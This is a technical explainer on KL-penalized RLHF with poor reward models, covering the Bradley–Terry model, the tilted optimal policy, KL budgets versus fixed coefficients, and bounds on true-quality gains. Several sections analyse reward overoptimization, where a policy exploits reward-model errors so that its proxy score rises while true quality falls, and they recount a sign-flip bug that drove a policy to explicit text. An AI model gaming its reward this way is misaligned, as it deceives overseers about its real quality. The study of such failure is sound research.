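# KL-constrained RLHF with a poor reward model: what the constraint costs and when to fix the reward first

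## The KL-constrained objective and its reward model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgments of its responses. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to predict those judgments as a single number, and then adjust the language model so that its responses score highly. The score is an imperfect measure of quality, so a language model trained on it for long enough tends to produce responses that score well but read badly. Most RLHF recipes therefore add a penalty for drifting from the starting model, usually measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Developers have to choose the strength of the penalty for each run, which is harder when the reward model is poor.

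### From comparisons to a score

The standard pipeline has three steps. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used to turn GPT-3 into InstructGPT. First, about 40 contractors wrote examples of good answers, and the team fine-tuned GPT-3 on roughly 13,000 prompts with such answers to produce the supervised fine-tuned (SFT) model. Next, the contractors ranked four to nine model responses to each of another 33,000 prompts, and the team trained a reward model on every pair within each ranking. In the last step, the SFT model generated responses to 31,000 further unlabeled prompts. The reward model scored each response, and PPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm that changes the model in small steps, raised the probability of the responses that scored well. The model being trained in this last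 step is called the policy, and it defines a probability distribution over responses to any given prompt.

Turning rankings into scores takes an assumption about how people choose. The usual one is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the probability of preferring response A to response B depend only on the gap between their scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

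When responses A and B have equal scores, people choose each about half the time. They choose A about 73% of the time when it scores 1 point higher, and about 88% when it scores 2 points higher. Training minimizes −ln σ(r(winner) − r(loser)) averaged over the labeled pairs. A pair contributes a loss of 0.31 if the reward model scores the winner 1 point higher than the loser, and 1.31 if it scores the winner 1 point lower. Zhao (2026) points out in *From Approximation to Emergence* that the data determine only the differences between scores for responses to the same prompt. Adding a constant to every score for one prompt doesn't change the loss, so a score of 3 has no absolute meaning. Scores for responses outside the range that people compared are extrapolations.

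Ouyang and colleagues found that their reward models picked the response labelers preferred 72.4% of the time, and 69.6% of the time for labelers who had contributed no training data. Both figures are close to the 72.6% rate at which the labelers agreed with one another. A reward model's score is a proxy reward, a stand-in for the true reward, which is the quality people actually want and is never used in training.

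### The objective

In the last step the policy π maximizes

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a prompt, y is a response sampled from the policy π, and r(x, y) is the proxy reward. The reference model π_ref is frozen and is usually the SFT model from which training starts. Drift is the average of ln π(y|x) − ln π_ref(y|x) over the policy's own responses, measured in nats because the logarithm is natural. The KL coefficient β sets how many points of reward the objective subtracts for each nat of drift. In practice, the training code estimates drift by sampling responses from the policy and computing this difference for each one.

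Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, and the reference model gives A 10% of the time and B 90%. Training moves the policy to an even split. The KL divergence is then

0.5 · ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 · ln(0.5/0.9) = 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats

If A scores one point more than B, the move raises the expected proxy reward by 0.4. With β = 0.02 the penalty is 0.01, so the move is well worth making. With β = 2 the penalty is 1.02, and the policy does better by shifting much less. The move breaks even at β = 0.78. A policy that always gave A would be ln 10, or 2.3 nats, from the reference.

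Real responses are long sequences of tokens (words or pieces of words), and the divergence adds up along the sequence. In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) trained a policy to continue stories in a happy tone and let it diverge from the reference by 10 nats over 24 tokens, or about 0.4 nats per token. A continuation sampled from that policy was, by geometric mean, about 22,000 (e^10) times as probable under the policy as under the reference.

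### A price or a budget

We can impose the constraint by fixing β and letting the trade-off with reward determine the divergence, or by fixing a KL budget K and maximizing the proxy reward subject to KL(π ‖ π_ref) ≤ K. For a given reward model, the two methods are interchangeable in principle, since each budget has a β that produces the same optimal policy.

A fixed β and a fixed KL budget have different effects when the reward model changes. If every score shrinks by a factor of ten, a run with fixed β behaves as though β had grown tenfold, so the break-even coefficient in the example above falls from 0.78 to 0.078. A run with a fixed budget is unaffected, because the best policy within K nats stays the same. "A strong constraint" is therefore ambiguous unless one knows which quantity the developer held fixed, and values of β from different projects are hard to compare unless the rewards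 have similar scales.

For summarization, Ziegler and colleagues fixed β at 0.1 or 0.03. Runs with the same β but different random seeds sometimes ended at quite different divergences, so for some experiments they chose a target divergence and let a controller adjust β. The controller raised β when the divergence was above target and lowered it when the divergence was below, by up to 2% per step. In *Lecture 10* of a 2026 post-training course, Lambert says that practice has since returned to a small fixed β, or to no KL term at all in many recipes whose rewards come from automatic checks.

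### Where the penalty came from and what it is for

Ziegler and colleagues introduced the penalty to preference training of pretrained language models, crediting the idea to 2017 and 2019 papers by Natasha Jaques and colleagues. Their appendix shows samples from a policy trained without the penalty on a sentiment classifier's reward. The samples are cheerful but incoherent, with strings such as "easily easily easily!" *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang et al., 2020) applied the penalty to summarizing Reddit posts, with the SFT model as the reference, and InstructGPT then applied it to following general instructions. Over these years, the penalty came to be used for several purposes, and it works better for some than for others.

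The KL term mainly keeps the policy near the responses on which the reward model was trained. Stiennon and colleagues give this as one of their two reasons for including it. The reward model's training comparisons come from an earlier policy, and as the current policy moves away from that one, the scores that training relies on for its responses become less reliable. *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) calls this problem "reward shift".

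The penalty also has to preserve fluency and existing skills. Ziegler and colleagues asked labelers to judge only the style of a continuation and explicitly relied on the KL term for coherence and relevance. Some evidence links drift to lost skills. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, cites work by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal in which the divergence between the original and the fine-tuned model, measured on the new task, closely predicted forgetting of older tasks (R² = 0.96). In the InstructGPT experiments, however, RLHF lowered scores on two reading-comprehension benchmarks, DROP and SQuAD, and the losses persisted even when Ouyang and colleagues raised β to 2.0, a hundred times their default, with the pretrained GPT-3 as the reference. Mixing pretraining text into the updates did repair them, at least on the smallest model.

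The remaining purpose of the KL term is to keep training stable. Stiennon and colleagues describe it as an entropy bonus, which rewards variety and discourages the policy from collapsing onto one kind of answer. This seems the weakest of the three justifications for the term. The divergence is an average over what the policy writes, so it is high when the policy writes things the reference would not, but good responses that the policy has stopped writing barely affect it. In the two-response example, total collapse onto A gives a divergence of 2.3 nats, a penalty of 0.05 points of reward at β = 0.02. *ARMOR* (2026) makes the same argument and reports an experiment that resumed training from a checkpoint where overoptimization sets in, using a range of KL coefficients. The penalty did not make training both stable and improving, and excessive penalties led to stagnation.

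A different KL term often helps restrain the policy. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) distinguishes the penalty toward the fixed reference from a penalty toward the current policy. The latter limits the size of each update but not the total distance the policy moves. From here on, "KL constraint" means the penalty toward the reference.

### Four ways for a reward model to be poor

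A single accuracy figure can hide faults that have little in common.

The simplest way a reward model can be poor is by correlating weakly with true quality, even on ordinary responses. Stiennon and colleagues measured a mild case by having labelers make small edits to improve summaries, then looking at the edits that also shortened them. Human evaluators preferred the edited version 76.4% of the time, but the larger reward model, with 6.7 billion parameters, scored it higher only 62.6% of the time because of a bias toward longer summaries.

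A reward model can also rank responses correctly but give them nearly equal scores. Pairwise accuracy does not detect this because it depends only on which score is higher. Noisy labels are one cause. If people choose the better response 55% of the time, the Bradley–Terry loss is lowest at a score gap of about 0.2, however much better that response is. At a given β, such small gaps give the policy little to gain from moving away from the reference, so it stays close even though the ranking is correct.

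Some reward model errors grow as the policy moves away from the training data. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons involved responses from supervised models, which is only where the policy starts. Stiennon and colleagues saw this kind of decay in ROUGE, an older automatic metric that scores a summary by its word overlap with a human-written one. ROUGE agreed with labelers about 57% of the time on summaries from the supervised model, but about 50% of the time, no better than chance, on summaries from the RLHF policy. Their learned reward models did better on the RLHF policy's summaries, at 62%. But when they optimized hard against an earlier reward model, its scores eventually became anti-correlated with human preference. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Wang, Liu and Blanchet, 2026) describes the general problem as an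 error that depends on the decision, because optimizing the policy changes which responses the reward model has to score.

Finally, a reward model may be right almost everywhere and very wrong on a few responses. For example, it might overrate by 50 points a response that the reference model produces once in a million samples. A test set of 10,000 comparisons will almost certainly miss this error, which adds only 0.00005 to the reference model's average score. But a policy that always gave that response would have a KL divergence of only 13.8 nats from the reference. The KL penalty would be 0.28 points at β = 0.02 and 27.6 at β = 2, both less than the 50 points gained from the error.

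### The claim and the opposite intuition

The claim under test is that a strong KL constraint helps when the reward model is accurate but leaves the policy stuck near the reference when it is not. If the policy can move only a few nats from the reference, it can mostly just re-weight responses that the reference already gives fairly often, so the gain depends on how well the reward model ranks those responses. An accurate reward model moves the policy toward better answers, while a poor one moves it according to noise and leaves it close to a mediocre reference, with little improvement. On this view, the problem lies in the reward model, or perhaps the reference, and adjusting β does not address it.

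The more common intuition is the opposite, that a worse reward model needs a tighter constraint. Ouyang and colleagues say they added the penalty to mitigate overoptimization, in which further training raises the proxy reward while the true reward falls. A reward model with more errors creates more opportunities for overoptimization, so it would seem to need a tighter constraint, and a perfect reward model would need none for this purpose.

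Wang and colleagues accept that staying near a reference can be a useful safeguard, but object that it also suppresses valuable improvement and leaves the objective unexamined. An accident at OpenAI illustrates the second objection. Ziegler and colleagues introduced a bug that flipped the signs of both the reward and the KL penalty. The policy still wrote natural language, but it optimized for the worst possible ratings and soon produced only sexually explicit text, whatever the prompt.

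The early papers do not provide enough evidence to choose between the two. Ouyang and colleagues tried a range of KL coefficients and found that human ratings were best at β of around 0.01 to 0.02 and poor at 0 and 2. They used only one reward model, so the experiment cannot show whether a worse one would have raised or lowered the best β.

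## How the constraint keeps the policy near the reference model

The KL-penalized objective has an exact solution, so we can work out part of how a worse reward model changes the effect of β without running an experiment. The best policy multiplies the reference model's probability for each response by a factor that depends on its reward model score. This formula shows which improvements a given β allows.

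### The optimal policy

Take a single prompt and leave it out of the notation. The task is to find probabilities π(y), summing to 1, that maximize

Σ π(y) r(y) − β Σ π(y) ln(π(y)/π_ref(y))

Adding a little probability to response y changes this sum, per unit added, by

r(y) − β [ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) + 1]

At the optimum this quantity is the same for every response. If it were higher for one response than for another, moving probability from the second to the first would raise the objective. Setting it equal to a constant and solving for π(y) shows that π(y) is proportional to π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β). The probabilities have to sum to 1, so

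π*(y) = π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β) / Z, where Z = Σ π_ref(y) · exp(r(y)/β)

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the formula in this way, using a Lagrange multiplier for the constant. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) has a shorter proof, which also rules out any other optimum. For any policy π, the objective equals

β ln Z − β · KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term does not depend on π, and the second is zero only when π equals π*.

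π* is known as an exponential tilt of the reference. Only differences between scores affect it, as in the Bradley–Terry loss. When β is large, every factor is close to 1 and the policy stays close to the reference. Zhao notes that as β falls toward zero, the policy concentrates on the highest-scoring response among those the reference can produce.

For any two responses A and B, Z cancels and leaves a simple rule, which GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, use throughout their analysis:

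ln(π*(A)/π*(B)) = ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B)) + (r(A) − r(B))/β

For two answers A and B to the same prompt, the log-odds of A over B under the optimal policy equal the log-odds under the reference model plus 1/β times the difference between A's reward score and B's. If the reward model gives a good answer and a mediocre one the same score, the optimal policy therefore produces them in the same proportion as the reference model, whatever β is.

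GX-Chen and colleagues checked the rule in a small simulation with two groups of high-scoring outputs. One group scored 0.75 and was fairly common under the reference model, with a log-probability of −4.05. The other scored 1.0 but was rarer, at −5.95. Under the rule, the policy should switch from the common group to the higher-scoring one when β falls below 0.25/1.90, or about 0.13. The trained policy switched between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

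### A cap on growth

If all scores lie between 0 and 1, then exp(r(y)/β) lies between 1 and e^(1/β), and so does Z, which is an average of such terms. Their ratio therefore lies between e^(−1/β) and e^(1/β), which limits how many times as probable a response can be under the optimal policy as under the reference. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) prove this bound for every policy that could be optimal under such scores in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*. If the scores span R points instead of one, the limits are e^(−R/β) and e^(R/β).

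The cap on how much a response's probability can rise above the reference model's is a factor of 2.7 at β = 1 and about 150 at β = 0.2. At β = 0.1 it is about 22,000, so a response that the reference gives once in a trillion samples can reach at most one in 45 million. At β = 0.02, InstructGPT's default, the cap is e^50, but it applies to the whole response. Over 200 tokens, that allows each token's probability to rise by a factor of 1.28 on average.

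A response with zero probability under the reference stays at zero, because any positive number multiplied by zero is zero. Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026) note in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits* that a policy that gives such a response any probability has infinite KL divergence, so no finite reward can offset the penalty. Language models rarely assign an exact zero, since their output layer gives every token some probability, so in practice what matters is how small the probability is.

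### A good answer that starts at 1%

Let the reference give a good answer 1% of the time and a mediocre one 99% of the time. The odds against the good answer are 99 to 1. For the policy to give it half the time, the score gap divided by β must cancel those odds:

gap/β = ln 99 ≈ 4.6

Suppose the good answer is truly 1 point better. If the reward model scores this gap correctly, the good answer reaches 50% probability when β is 1/4.6, or about 0.22.

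If β stays at that value but the reward model scores the answers only 0.2 points apart, still in the correct order, the gap divided by β falls to 0.92. This multiplies the odds of the good answer by 2.5 instead of 99, so its share rises from 1% to only about 2.5%. Both reward models have perfect pairwise accuracy, but the policy trained with the first gives the good answer twenty times as often.

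A third reward model scores the mediocre answer 1 point higher than the good one. The odds against the good answer grow by another factor of 99, and its share falls to about 0.01%.

The reference also limits the policy when the reward model's scores are accurate. If the good answer starts at 0.01% rather than 1%, the correct gap of 1 point at the same β raises it only to about 1%. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) argue more generally in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that the optimal policy inherits the reference's bias even when the reward model represents human preferences perfectly. They want the policy to give answers in the proportions people prefer them, rather than to maximize quality, but the arithmetic is the same. They also sampled pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B and found that the reference usually gave one response nearly all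 of the pair's combined probability, while the reward model's preferences were much more even.

Lopsided odds therefore seem to be normal for individual responses. Xiao and colleagues suggest that length may explain much of this, since a response's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities and shrinks as the response gets longer. Their pairs probably make good answers look rarer than they are, because a good answer can be worded in many ways and the probabilities of all the wordings add up.

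### How far the policy moves

With many possible responses, the spread of the scores takes the place of the single gap. Dong, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching*, prove an exact identity for tilted policies. Write s for 1/β. As s rises from zero, the divergence from the reference grows at the rate

d KL/ds = s · Var(r)

where Var(r) is the variance of the scores under the policy at that value of s. If the variance stays roughly constant along the way, adding up these increments gives

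KL(π* ‖ π_ref) ≈ Var(r) / (2β²)

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* (2026) arrives at the same half-variance expression for normally distributed scores, for which it is exact.

At β = 0.2, the policy moves 12.5 nats from the reference model if the scores have a standard deviation of 1 point, but 0.125 nats if the standard deviation is 0.1. Only the spread among responses to the same prompt matters, so a reward model may give very different scores to different prompts and still hardly move the policy on any of them.

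The approximation fails when a rare response matters a lot. In the two-answer example with the correct gap, it predicts that the policy will move 0.10 nats, but the policy moves 1.61 nats. The score variance is small at the start, when the good answer is rare, and about 25 times larger once the policy gives both answers equally often. Score variance measured on the reference model's samples can therefore understate how far the policy will move.

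The formula doesn't include the accuracy of the scores, so wrong scores move the policy as far as correct scores with the same spread. At a fixed β, the policy stays close to the reference model under a poor reward model only if the reward model's fault is that it gives similar scores to different responses.

*Reward Tilting via Semantic Noising* also compares the policy that a proxy reward produces with the policy that the true reward would have produced at the same β. When both rewards are normally distributed under the reference, the divergence between these two policies, as a fraction of the reference's own divergence from the ideal one, is

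Var(true reward − proxy reward) / Var(true reward)

If the proxy shrinks every true reward difference to a fifth, 64% of the reference model's divergence from the ideal policy remains after training. If the proxy reverses every difference, the divergence quadruples. If it adds random noise with twice the variance of the true reward, the divergence doubles. In the last two cases, training moves the policy further from the ideal, and a stronger penalty would have limited the damage.

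### A fixed budget gets spent

A run that fixes a KL budget K also ends at a tilt of the reference. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) gives the solution, in which a multiplier set by the budget takes the place of β. For normally distributed scores with standard deviation σ, the variance formula gives its value:

β = σ / √(2K)

With a budget of 8 nats, this works out to β = σ/4. The effective β scales with the scores, which is why rescaling them makes no difference under a budget. The two-answer example shows the difference between the methods:

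| Score gap | Good answer at β = 0.22 | KL at β = 0.22 | Good answer with a budget of 1.61 nats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (correct) | 50% | 1.61 nats | 50% |
| 0.2 (compressed) | 2.5% | 0.008 nats | 50% |
| −1 (reversed) | 0.01% | 0.009 nats | 0% |

Under the budget, compressing the scores does no harm. The reversed reward model does slightly more harm than before, because the policy drops the good answer altogether. Dropping it uses only 0.01 nats, since the mediocre answer already had 99% of the probability, so most of the budget goes unused. This is unusual, because the highest-scoring long response is nearly always rare under the reference, and the policy will use the whole budget to move toward it, whether or not the score is right.

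A KL budget therefore changes how a poor reward model fails. If the model's scores barely differ, a policy trained at a fixed β stays close to the reference. A policy trained with a fixed budget still uses the whole budget, following whatever differences the scores contain, including noise. Either policy may end up no better than the reference, but only the fixed-β failure shows up as a KL near zero. A very small budget can also limit a policy trained on perfect scores. With 0.1 nats, the best possible policy gives the good answer only about 8% of the time.

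Dong and colleagues argue for budgets because, in their view, no single fixed coefficient can both exploit a reliable score and protect against an unreliable one. They work on simulated robot control, using a learned estimate of each action's value in place of a reward model. Their method adjusts the coefficient throughout training to keep the divergence within a budget. It succeeded on 68% of attempts across 50 tasks, against 46% for the strongest alternative. The method also builds the coefficient into how the policy generates actions, so the budget may not account for the whole gain. The best budget varied with the structure of the task, so someone still has to choose it.

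### When the policy is locked

These results give a definition for the claim that a strong constraint can trap a policy. A policy is locked near a suboptimal region, for a given prompt, when the reference's usual responses are poor, better ones are rare under the reference, and the scored advantage of the better ones is too small to pay the KL penalty. If the better responses have total probability p under the reference and score Δ points higher than the rest, they remain a minority as long as

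Δ < β · ln((1 − p)/p)

The advantage divided by β has to exceed the logarithm, which is 2.2 if the better responses start at a probability of 10%, 6.9 if they start at 0.1%, and 13.8 if they start at one in a million.

There is no trap when the reference is already good, since people then want the policy to stay close to it, or when better responses are already common. A better reference can thus make up for a weak reward model. If the good answer in the example starts at 30%, the compressed gap of 0.2 points raises it to 52% at the same β that left it at 2.5% before.

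At the coefficients InstructGPT used, the constraint holds a policy near the reference less tightly than the example suggests. With β = 0.02, even the compressed gap would raise the good answer from 1% to over 99%, and it would fail to make that answer the more likely one only if it started below about one in 22,000. With β = 2, a full point of advantage multiplies the odds by only 1.65, which is consistent with the poor human ratings the InstructGPT team found at that setting. But good long responses can easily be rare enough for the constraint to hold them back, even at the lower coefficient. Suppose the better responses share a style that the reference makes 0.1 nats less likely per token than its usual one. Over 300 tokens this adds up to 30 nats, and at β = 0.02 the style needs a scored advantage of 0.6 points to become as common as the old one.

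Lowering β moves a locked policy toward the better responses only if Δ is positive. If Δ is zero, their share stays the same, and if Δ is negative, their share shrinks as β falls. Lowering β also makes rare bad responses more common when the proxy reward overrates them. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues, 2026) studies a model that gives a good output most of the time and a bad one with probability ε, where the proxy reward wrongly scores the bad outputs γ points higher. The bad outputs reach half of all responses once γ/β equals ln((1 − ε)/ε). For ε = 1% that is ln 99, the same threshold as for the good answer earlier. The penalty depends on how rare a response is, so it treats a rare improvement and an equally rare mistake the same way.

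### Locked or unfinished

A policy that stays near the reference may not be locked there by the constraint. The formula for π* describes the best policy for the objective, and a real run may stop well short of it. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (2025) states that a policy π falls β · KL(π ‖ π*) below the best achievable value of the objective, which also follows from the short proof of the optimum.

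In the two-answer example, a policy that never moves from the reference falls short by 0.14 points if the scores are correct, so training has not yet achieved most of the available gain. With the compressed scores, the shortfall is only 0.001 points, so more training steps would change very little.

Compressed scores also slow training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves that the gradient shrinks toward zero when reward variance is low, so the policy may move only slowly toward an optimum that is itself close to the reference. Rare responses cause a separate delay, because training can only reinforce responses that the policy samples. If the reference gives an answer once in a million times, a run that draws 100,000 responses to the prompt has about a 10% chance of sampling it. The run would probably miss that answer even if the optimal policy gave it half the time.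 Limits on the size of each update can slow the policy further.

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (2022) shows that a narrow reference can disrupt training on control tasks. The reference's average action achieved 60% of the best possible performance, and the experimenters varied only how much its actions spread around that average. As the spread shrank toward zero, the KL term and the gradients grew explosively, training became unstable, and returns stalled or collapsed. These policies output continuous actions, where a small step away from a very narrow reference produces an enormous penalty, so the result may apply only loosely to language models.

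## How much true quality a given amount of KL can buy

A policy's KL divergence from the reference model limits how much its proxy reward can rise, but only part of that rise is an improvement in true quality. That part depends on how closely the proxy reward tracks the true reward among responses to the same prompt. The number of comparisons used to train the reward model also limits the improvement, however much divergence the developer allows.

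### The exchange rate

Suppose the proxy and true rewards of the reference model's responses to one prompt are jointly Gaussian. The average true reward then rises linearly with the proxy score. Let σ be the standard deviation of the true reward, σ_r that of the proxy score, and ρ the correlation between them.

Multiplying a bell curve by exp(r/β) moves its center up by σ_r²/β and leaves its width unchanged. By the variance formula, this move uses K = σ_r²/(2β²) nats, so the average proxy score rises by σ_r√(2K). A response that scores one σ_r above average has, on average, ρσ more true reward than a typical one. Training re-weights responses by their scores alone, so this relation still holds afterwards, and

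gain in true reward = ρσ√(2K)

With a KL budget of K = 2 nats, √(2K) = 2, so optimizing a reward model with ρ = 0.9 raises true reward by 1.8σ, and optimizing one with ρ = 0.3 raises it by 0.6σ. To reach 1.8σ with the worse model, the policy would need √(2K) = 6, or 18 nats. The KL needed for a given improvement grows as 1/ρ², so dividing the correlation by three multiplies the required KL by nine.

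Best-of-n sampling, which draws n responses from the reference and keeps the one with the highest proxy score, helps show how large these amounts of KL are. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) proves that its KL divergence from the reference is at most ln n − (n − 1)/n nats. This bound is 2 nats when n is about 19 and 18 nats when n is about 180 million.

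Reward model developers report pairwise accuracy more often than correlation. In the Gaussian case, ρ = 0.9 means the reward model ranks 86% of pairs of responses to the same prompt in their true order, and ρ = 0.3 means 60%. An accuracy of 70% corresponds to ρ = 0.59.

The proxy score does not show when a given amount of KL yields little true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent Gaussian noise, a fraction ρ² of any rise in the proxy is real. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, derive this fraction as Var(true)/(Var(true) + Var(noise)). At 2 nats and ρ = 0.3, the proxy reward rises by 6.7σ but the true reward rises by only 0.6σ. At ρ = 0.9, the proxy rises by only 2.2σ, so the training curve looks better with the worse reward model.

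### Where the rate stops holding

For other distributions, the formula is an approximation that holds when K is small. As 1/β rises from zero, the average true reward grows at a rate equal to its covariance with the proxy, ρσσ_r, and the divergence is about σ_r²/(2β²). Combining the two gives the same formula. It can underestimate the gain. In the earlier example of a good answer that starts at 1%, a correct reward model gained 0.49 points for 1.61 nats, while the formula predicts 0.18.

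Mroueh proves a more general ceiling. If extreme rewards are no more common under the reference than under a Gaussian, a KL divergence of K nats can raise the average reward by at most σ√(2K), where σ describes the tails of the reward distribution and can exceed its standard deviation. No training algorithm can beat this ceiling, but it can be higher for a reference that occasionally produces exceptionally good responses, because its rewards have a heavier upper tail.

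The formula's estimate can also be far too high, because two reward models with the same correlation can make very different errors. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that when the error is heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high proxy reward with almost no KL divergence and no improvement in true reward. They also prove that if the error is light-tailed and independent of the true reward, and the true reward is unbounded, then the true reward achieved rises without limit as β falls to zero.

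Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, use the correlation to prove a lower bound on the true gain without assumptions about the shape of the errors. They start from the proxy gain and subtract a penalty for drift from the reference policy. The penalty uses the χ² divergence, which is the average of (π/π_ref − 1)² over the reference's responses. This divergence grows much faster than KL when a policy concentrates on rare responses. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) gives the penalty's strength as σ_r√(1 − ρ²), which is 0.44σ_r at ρ = 0.9 and 0.95σ_r at ρ = 0.3.

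For Gaussian proxy scores, the χ² divergence of the tilted policy is e^(2K) − 1. Improvement is then guaranteed only until (1 − ρ²)(e^(2K) − 1) reaches 2K, at about 1.4 nats for ρ = 0.9 and 0.09 nats for ρ = 0.3. Beyond that point, some pattern of errors with the same correlation would leave the policy worse than the reference. The 1.8σ computed above at 2 nats therefore assumes that the errors do not follow such a pattern.

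ρ has to be the correlation within prompts, because in RLHF the policy chooses among responses to a single prompt. *Ninety-Six Percent Correct* (Viola, 2026) shows that a correlation pooled over many tasks can be high merely because an evaluator distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones. In one example, two evaluators both have a pooled correlation of 0.954 with real outcomes on three tasks, but one picks the best candidate on two of the tasks and the other on none.

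*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) proves that if one keeps only responses above a proxy score threshold, the correlation between proxy and true reward among them falls to zero as the threshold rises, even in Gaussian cases where their true reward keeps rising. A low correlation among heavily selected responses is therefore not enough to show that selection has begun to do harm.

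### What a preference dataset can support

The analysis so far takes the reward model's accuracy as given. In *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) ask how large the gain can be when the only information about quality is M pairwise comparisons.

A simplified version of the problem is to pick one response from a list of n. Each response has a true reward drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean μ and standard deviation σ. A prompt makes each response admissible with probability p, independently of the others. The dataset records which response is better in each of M pairs, and whoever chooses the pairs doesn't know the rewards or the future prompt. The reference policy picks an admissible response without regard to reward, so its average reward is μ. The trained policy can use the comparisons, but its average KL divergence from the reference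 can be at most K nats.

The parameter p is a proxy for how well preference data transfers between prompts. At p = 1, every response is a candidate answer to every prompt, so every comparison is useful for every prompt. At p = 0.01, only about 1% of the compared responses are relevant to any one prompt.

Aouad and colleagues prove that no policy in this model can gain more than

σ√(2 · min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)})

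The proof derives a limit from the divergence and another from the data, and the smaller of the two applies.

The divergence limit rests on a standard inequality. If one distribution is K nats from another, the average of any quantity f under the first is at most K plus the logarithm of the average of e^f under the second. Let f be t(R − μ), where R is the true reward of the chosen response and t is any positive number. Under the reference, R is Gaussian, so the logarithm is at most t²σ²/2. Dividing by t gives

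gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

The right-hand side is smallest at t = √(2K)/σ, where it equals σ√(2K). This is the exchange rate with ρ = 1.

The data limit comes from counting. M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses. The labels contain no information about any other response, so choosing one of those gains nothing on average. The gain therefore cannot exceed the expected value of the best compared response that is admissible, counted as zero if all of them fall below μ. On average at most 2pM compared responses are admissible. The same kind of calculation as before, now with up to 2pM Gaussians, gives

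gain ≤ ln(1 + 2pM)/t + tσ²/2

and the best t turns this into σ√(2 ln(1 + 2pM)).

This argument does not depend on the content of the labels, so the limit would be the same even if people reported the exact reward of every compared response. Noisier labels therefore affect how close a policy can come to the limit, but not the limit itself.

To show that the bound is roughly attainable, Aouad and colleagues construct a dataset and a policy. The dataset contains a comparison of every pair among about √(2M) responses, which reveals their full ranking. The policy draws about e^K of the admissible ones at random and picks the highest-ranked. The gain grows as σ√(2 · min{K, ln(p√(2M))}) when both the budget and the data are large. For fixed p, taking the square root of M halves its logarithm, so the construction achieves at least about 1/√2, or 71%, of the upper bound. With noisy Bradley–Terry labels,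 the policy ranks responses by the fraction of comparisons they win, and the gain grows at the same rate once M is large enough.

The model leaves out real reward models' ability to generalize from one response to others. Its rewards are independent, so comparing two responses gives no information about any other response. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, acknowledge the same limitation in a closely related model and extend their theorem to groups of outcomes that share a single reward. Each "response" here can reasonably be read in a similar way, as a kind of response that can recur across prompts.

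### Setting the budget from the data

Aouad and colleagues conclude that the KL budget K should grow like ln(pM). A smaller budget leaves some of the information in the comparisons unused, while a larger one lets the policy diverge further than the data can improve quality and risks overoptimization.

At p = 1, 1,000 comparisons support at most 7.6 nats and a gain of 3.9σ, while a million support at most 14.5 nats and 5.4σ. A thousand times as much data thus raises the bound on the gain by only about 38%, and doubling it from 3.9σ would take about 8 trillion comparisons. More data helps more when p is small. At p = 0.01, the same thousandfold increase raises the bound from 2.5σ to 4.5σ, or by 80%.

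The rule is better for adjusting a budget than for choosing one from scratch. Nobody knows p for a real dataset, and the budgets implied by the upper and lower bounds differ by about a factor of two (14.5 and 7.3 nats for a million comparisons at p = 1). But both budgets grow slowly with the amount of data. Each tenfold increase in comparisons justifies at most 2.3 more nats, or 1.15 by the lower bound, so a developer who has tuned K on one dataset and then collects ten times as much similar data has little reason to loosen the constraint by more than that.

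Once K exceeds ln(1 + 2pM), the bound is flat, so the theorem does not predict a decline if K is too large. The proxy in the construction scores each response by its expected true reward given the comparisons, so for any policy that relies on the same information, the average proxy reward equals the average true reward. Loosening the constraint on such a proxy can waste divergence but cannot reduce expected quality. A neural network trained on the same comparisons lacks this property, and whether quality falls beyond the plateau is an empirical question. Gao and colleagues, for instance, found that their gold reward, a larger reward model's score used in place of the true reward, rose and then fell.

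### The experiment

To test the predicted effect of data, Aouad and colleagues used the reward model Llama-3.3-Nemotron-70B-Reward as the gold reward. They sampled 600 responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct to each of 1,000 prompts, paired them, and labeled each pair by gold reward, producing 300,000 comparisons. They trained proxy reward models with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on 600 to 300,000 of these comparisons.

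Aouad and colleagues evaluated on 128 other prompts, with 8,192 responses to each from the same reference. They optimized against each proxy by best-of-N, with N up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold reward at any N. They also applied the exponential tilt of the optimal policy to the same responses. Both methods only select or re-weight samples from the reference. They left training a policy by reinforcement learning to future work.

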